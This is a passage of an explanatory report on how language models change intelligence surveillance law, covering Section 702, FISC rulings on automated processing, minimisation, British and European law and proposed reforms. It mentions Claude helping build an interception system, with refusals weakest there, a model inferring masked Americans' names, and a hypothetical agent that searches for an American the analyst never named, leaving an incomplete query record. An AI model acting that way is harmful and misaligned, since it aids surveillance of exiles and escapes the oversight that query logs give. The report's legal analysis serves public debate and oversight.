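Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its index of general ability. For cyber tasks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months.

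The gap matters less for translation than these figures suggest. Open-weight models came close to the leading models in the tests of translation and of identifying anonymous writers. The users in Anthropic's surveillance cases did not have the company's most powerful models, so some could probably have done the same work with a model running on their own computers, as the Chinese province with 300 operators mostly did.

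Closed models have a larger advantage in writing and running complex software, which is what the Malian consultant used Claude for. An AI company that wanted to slow the spread of surveillance might therefore achieve more by scrutinising requests to build interception systems than requests to translate messages. The engineering requests are also fewer and more distinctive, although Claude's refusals were weakest there.

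Unit 8200's Arabic model is the best available evidence of how much delay a company can cause by refusing. OpenAI turned the unit down, and the unit was still training its own model up to two years after ChatGPT appeared. It spent part of that time on dialects that OpenAI's model did not handle anyway. A unit in the same position today could immediately download a capable model and start training it on its own recordings.

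Delay can still be useful. A few months may give an exile time to change phones or leave a country, and an operation that has to move to a weaker model will make more mistakes, though some of those will harm the people it watches. The companies cannot extend the delay for long by themselves, because a state that has downloaded a model that translates well enough can keep using it despite any later refusal, ban or contract.

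## Laws and oversight written for human readers

A state that runs its own model is not bound by AI companies' rules, but its laws may still limit what it does with the calls and messages it holds. Many of those laws apply when a person listens, reads or searches for a name. That worked while only people could understand the material. Software can now read everything an agency has stored before anyone asks a question, and courts and lawyers disagree about which limits apply to this kind of reading.

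### Limits that begin when somebody listens

American police who tap a phone in a criminal case have to minimise what they intercept. An agent typically listens to the start of a call, stops if it is unrelated to the crime, and checks back now and then. An agent who doesn't know the language cannot tell when to stop, so since 1986 the wiretap statute (18 U.S.C. 2518(5)) has let police minimise afterwards if no expert in the language is reasonably available.

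Congress had human experts in mind. If live machine translation counts as an expert, agents would have to stop recording family gossip in Pashto, just as they must in English, which would give callers some privacy. If only a linguist counts, agents could keep recording everything even while following the call live through machine translation. A police force that wants more material therefore has a reason to argue in court that machine translation is unreliable, while using it to decide which recordings to play.

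The word "collection" raises a similar problem. Under a 1982 Defense Department regulation, electronic data counted as collected only once an intelligence agency had processed it into intelligible form, so a recording that nobody had transcribed or translated was arguably not collected. In 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, defended his statement to the Senate that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. He told NBC that, to him, collecting meant "taking the book off the shelf and opening it up and reading it". By Clapper's analogy, an LLM that translates and indexes a whole archive opens every book, even though no official has read a page. The department's 2016 manual closed part of this gap by counting information as collected when an agency receives it.

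### Section 702 from target to search

Section 702 covers foreigners abroad whose communications pass through American companies. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence each year ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which sits in secret, to approve procedures for choosing targets, for minimisation and for queries. The court does not approve individual targets.

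An NSA analyst chooses each target and has to judge that the person is outside the United States, is not an American (a citizen or permanent resident) and is a reasonable source of foreign intelligence. The analyst may presume that someone of unknown nationality is foreign. The government then orders US companies to hand over the target's messages, or the NSA takes them as they travel over internet cables. The NSA, CIA, FBI and National Counterterrorism Center have access to the results, which include messages that Americans exchanged with the target.

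Before searching the raw messages, an analyst needs a foreign-intelligence purpose, search terms that are not overly broad, and a written justification based on facts. Under the minimisation rules, agencies delete irrelevant information about Americans and, in most reports, replace their names with a label such as "USP1".

If each of the nearly 350,000 targets in 2025 exchanged 30 messages a day of 100 words each, the agencies would receive about a billion words daily. By the FBI's planning standard, 70 linguists would need a year to read one day's messages. GPT-6 Luna could read them for about $140.

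The NSA also collects communications outside the United States under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order. Faiza Patel writes in Just Security that this collection is almost certainly far larger than collection under Section 702. The order permits bulk collection, no court supervises the collection, and the FBI has no specific rules for searching the results for Americans. Most of the public argument about such searches concerns Section 702, the smaller and better-supervised programme.

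### The FBI's searches for Americans

Agencies cannot target an American under Section 702, but they can search the stored messages for an American's name, number or address without a warrant. The FBI repeatedly broke the rules on these searches. It ran searches on protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement. The FISC called the violations "persistent and widespread".

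In 2024 Congress required FBI agents to record their reasons for each search for Americans' data under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. It also required the Justice Department to audit the searches. The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024. The number rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

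Defenders of the programme consider this a success. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cited a staff report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, which found that the FBI had followed the newest query rules 98.5 per cent of the time. Board staff also raised the concern that agents may now avoid searches they ought to make. The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026), and credits the programme with stopping an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. The 60 per cent figure measures the usefulness of the whole programme, which few critics dispute, but not how much of the briefing depends on searches for Americans.

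The Brennan Center objects that the search counts are incomplete. In August 2024, Justice Department officials learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that could pick out an American's messages without anyone counting, justifying or approving the search. A compliance rate of 98.5 per cent on 7,413 searches would mean about 110 violations, but nobody outside the government knows how many uncounted searches such tools added.

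The FISC ruled on such tools in an opinion dated 17 March 2026, which is still secret. *Senators* (2026), an article that summarises reporting by WIRED and others, says the court found that narrowing intercepted data to an American's messages amounts to searching for that American, and that it ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools. The court still approved the programme for another year. The Justice Department is appealing parts of the ruling.

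A separate dispute concerns whether these searches need a warrant. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident whom the FBI arrested in 2011, pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. In 2019 a federal appeals court held in his case that each search for an American must be reasonable under the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, even if the government collected the messages lawfully. It compared the stored messages to a phone that police have lawfully seized but need a warrant to search. In 2025 a federal court went further and found the warrantless searches unconstitutional, according to Cameron's *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI's Warrantless Wiretap Access* (2026).

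The FISC disagrees because it weighs the programme as a whole, and considers the rules on targets, minimisation and queries protective enough that a search needs no separate constitutional test. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* sides with the FISC because the store holds only messages connected with foreign targets, which cover much less of an American's life than a phone does. That argument is good for somebody who once emailed a foreign official, but weaker for an immigrant who writes every day to a brother abroad whom the NSA has targeted. Such people often write in the languages that agencies had most trouble reading, so they lose more privacy than most Americans when software can read everything.

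### A law that lapsed without ending the surveillance

Congress failed to agree on renewing Section 702, which expired on 12 June 2026. Collection under it continues because a transitional rule keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center calculates that the FISC's March approval runs until 17 March 2027.

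If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. With as many targets as in 2025, it would have to file about 1,400 applications every working day. It would have to stop collecting most targets' messages unless it found another legal basis for doing so. In June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill any gap. Such an order could leave the surveillance with less court supervision than it has now.

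In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to do so before the new Congress takes office, but Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, opposes renewal without major reforms, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

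Congress is debating, but the public has not seen the court's latest ruling. The administration had 180 days to publish the opinion and missed the 13 September deadline. The privacy group EPIC sued on 24 November to obtain it.

### When a model reads the whole store

The FISC has ruled on automation in two opinions, both public in redacted form. In 2023 it approved new NSA procedures that separate "processing" from queries. Processing includes anything needed to make messages intelligible, and "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize such information". An action no longer counts as processing when the software shows messages to a person, or when it uses them for investigation, analysis or prevention without a person involved.

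Translation fits this definition easily, because it makes messages intelligible. A linguist who listened to a call was a person inspecting it, but software that does the same work for the whole store is probably only preparing it for search. Applied to other uses of language models, the definition seems to give these results:

| What the software does | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Translates every stored message into English | Processing |
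| Labels messages by topic, or as possible threats | Processing, until somebody sees the labels |
| Answers a question that an analyst types | A query by the analyst |
| Sends analysts a daily list of suspicious messages | No longer processing, but unclear whose query it is |
| Adds someone to a no-fly list | No longer processing, because the software acts on the information |

In 2024 the court approved a classified CIA system that automatically analyses messages as they arrive. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* infers that the system resembles a search engine with an LLM. In such a search engine, the model converts each message and the analyst's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the engine returns the messages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The court accepted this because the system returns nothing until an analyst submits a query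 that follows the rules.

The note concludes that the court has in effect limited AI to preparing the database, and that analysts must start every search. Somebody has to justify a query before seeing the messages, and an AI system probably could not give a reason based on facts without reading them first.

This leaves a gap when LLM agents run the searches. Suppose an analyst asks, with a good reason, who is moving money for a foreign network. The agent runs 40 searches, finds an American accountant's name in the third, and uses it in the next 37, though the analyst never typed it. The court treated everything from the search terms to the retrieved messages as a single action, so the agency might record one query about foreigners. Patel warns that a model can create its own search terms this way, leaving an incomplete record of whom it searched for.

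The reported ruling of March 2026 points in the other direction. If picking an American's messages out of a foreign target's mailbox is a search for that American, then an AI agent that does this should follow the same rules. But lawyers outside the government cannot tell how far the court's reasoning extends until it is public, and the appeal could narrow it.

### Keeping messages and hiding names

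Patel explains that agencies must delete most unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official decides in writing to keep it for foreign intelligence. The rule worked partly because reading was slow, and analysts could only justify keeping messages they had read. If an agency wanted to keep a million 500-word messages, GPT-6 Luna could read them all and write a 100-word justification for each, at a total cost of about $130. An official who spent 30 seconds on each justification would need more than four years of full-time work to sign them all. Signing in batches would be quicker but would involve little real review.

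Software also weakens the rule that replaces names in reports with labels such as "USP1". Officials who want the name have to ask the agency that wrote the report, which records the request and its decision. An LLM with several reports about the same person might work out the name without anyone requesting it, much as Claude usually did in Ko and colleagues' experiment.

### Whether a machine can invade privacy

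In December 2005, days after newspapers revealed that the NSA was wiretapping without warrants, Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in the Washington Post that computers could not invade anyone's privacy. He wrote that they sifted intercepted data for names and numbers of interest, and that "a computer is not a sentient being". He thought the sifting protected privacy because it kept intelligence officers from reading most messages.

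Human listeners can do harm that software does not. For example, soldiers in Unit 8200 passed around Palestinians' private photographs. In 2023, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court similarly considered automated processing less intrusive than human review. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, most legal scholars still hold that a computer cannot intrude on privacy by itself.

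But Posner's computers only found messages for a person to judge, whereas a language model can also judge them. The FISC recognised this danger, giving the example of software that adds an American to a no-fly list with no human involved. The note responds with a test it calls observability. Under this test, information inside a computer system raises no privacy issue until it reaches a person or causes something people can observe, such as a ban on flying.

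That test is clear enough for a court to apply, but it has two weaknesses. First, people change their behaviour when they believe a machine is reading, before anything observable happens to them. In Xu's experiment, students who learned about digital surveillance became less willing to take part in politics. Second, translating and indexing a store makes it easier to use. Once software has translated an FBI tape that no one has heard, an agent who becomes interested in the caller no longer has to wait for a linguist.

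The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, held in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021) that merely storing data about someone's private life interferes with the right to privacy, even if only a few people could interpret the data, and only with a computer. The court considered interception followed by immediate deletion a minor interference, and found the need for safeguards greatest when an analyst examines someone's messages. The European Union's highest court took a similar view in a 2020 case on French law, treating automated screening of everyone's traffic and location data as an interference regardless of later use.

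The European position fits language models better, because its safeguards can apply while the software is working, before it produces a name. The Strasbourg court still accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if an independent body authorises the operation and supervision continues to the end. It ruled against Britain because ministers rather than an independent body had approved the warrants, the applications had not described the kinds of selectors, and nobody had separately approved the selectors tied to individuals.

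### Britain and the European Union

The British law in that case restricted which material officials "read, looked at or listened to". Parliament replaced it with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which requires a judicial commissioner to approve a minister's warrant. Officials may select bulk material for examination only for listed purposes, and only if the selection is necessary and proportionate.

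The Act also restricts the use of bulk interception to read the messages of people in Britain. Without a further warrant, officials may not select content using criteria that refer to a person known to be in the British Islands in order to find that person's communications. Searching for a London phone number without that warrant plainly breaks this rule. A question about who is planning to disrupt a port refers to nobody in particular, yet an LLM could answer it with messages from someone in London. American law has almost the same gap.

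British agencies probably have tools that could do this, since Privacy International lists translation and summarisation among the agencies' likely uses of AI. Parliament amended the Act in 2024 to loosen the rules on large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, partly because the agencies wanted such data to train machine-learning models. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors can examine the agencies' systems, and people who suspect unlawful surveillance can complain to a special tribunal.

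The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for many police and border systems but excludes those that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force used an intelligence agency's translation system to investigate crimes, the Act would apply to that use. An agency that used the system only for intelligence would be subject only to its own country's law and the European Court of Human Rights.

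### What the proposed reforms would catch

The best-known reform would require a warrant for searches about Americans. The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026, a bipartisan bill, would impose this requirement on the FBI. Judges would enforce it, and it would stop searches such as the one for 19,000 donors. It would also keep the FBI from reading an American's messages just because a model had flagged that person. In the invented country of 10 million, fewer than one in a hundred flagged people were plotters, and no judge would regard that as probable cause.

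Defenders of warrantless searches have long objected to a warrant rule because the FBI also searches for Americans whom foreign hackers or kidnappers have targeted. The FBI does not suspect these people of anything, so it might be unable to get a warrant in time to warn them. An exception for victims could solve much of this problem. The larger limitation is that a warrant rule protects only Americans, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out, whereas the translator shortage mostly protected foreigners. Another presidential order gives people from some allied countries weaker protections. The rule would also not cover questions that name nobody.

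Lawmakers or the FISC could close that last gap by counting a model's access as a query. If every message that a model read counted, the hypothetical Section 702 store would generate about as many queries each minute as the FBI reported for all of 2025. Counting results would be more useful. An agency would then record a search for an American whenever software named, described or ranked that person for an official. This would cover the filtering tools and the agent that searched for the accountant, but not labels that nobody had yet seen. The FISC could impose such a rule when it approves each year's procedures, though it has no power over collection under Executive Order 12333.

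Logs would make any of these rules easier to enforce. Software can record every message it reads, every instruction it receives and every answer it gives, whereas a linguist's decision to ignore a call left little trace. But officials decide what to log, and the FBI's first filtering tool did not log its searches. Auditors could test a system by planting messages from fictional Americans and checking whether it surfaced them and logged the search. Patel proposes that Congress require agencies to disclose how their models are trained and perform, and to demonstrate that the rules on retention, names and queries still work. Inspectors or the FISC could then check the demonstrations.

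Limits on how much an agency may collect and keep apply however a query is defined, and they can protect foreigners too. No model can read a message that the agency never collected or has already deleted. Patel notes that the scale of collection helped to end the NSA's bulk phone-records programme and another that gathered messages merely mentioning a target. A deletion rule would now have to cover the original messages, their translations, summaries and indexes, and any models the agency has trained on them. Without that, Unit 8200 could delete every recording it used for its Arabic model and still keep much of what it gained from them.

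Civil liberties groups also want Congress to stop agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) includes this demand in its campaign against a quick renewal of Section 702. Purchased data is largely about movements and habits, so the ban would do little about machine translation of private messages, but it would make it harder to attach a name and address to a translated message. The ban would be comparatively easy to enforce because purchases leave contracts and invoices. Companies can also set such limits before Congress does, as OpenAI did with its clause on purchased data.

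Independent inspectors could find violations that an agency does not report. The Justice Department's inspector general, whose auditors counted the recordings the FBI had not listened to, could also count what the FBI's software processes and how often it is wrong. Inspectors would need linguists who know Pashto to check a model's translation of a Pashto call, so the translator shortage would also limit oversight, though a small random sample would be enough to estimate the error rate.

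Inspectors also need protection from the officials they inspect. President Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum. That may be why the board's staff, rather than the board itself, issued the favourable report of April 2026.

### States without independent courts

Each of these reforms requires someone outside the agency who can order it to stop and expect it to obey. Even in the United States, it is uncertain whether anyone can do this, since the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has renewed Section 702 despite years of violations and the administration missed the deadline for publishing the latest ruling.

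China's constitution protects private correspondence, with an exception for state security and criminal investigation. Its courts answer to the Communist Party, so no independent body would enforce a rule on counting queries there. In Mali, the consultant who built Lakana 360 had the warrant step removed despite the country's law on court orders.

Exiles can sometimes sue in the courts of the country where they live. In 2022 the High Court in London allowed Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi dissident in Britain, to sue Saudi Arabia over spyware. Researchers had found traces of it on his phones. If a government instead copies an exile's calls to relatives from its own phone network and has a model transcribe them, it leaves nothing on the exile's phone, so the exile would have little evidence to take to court.
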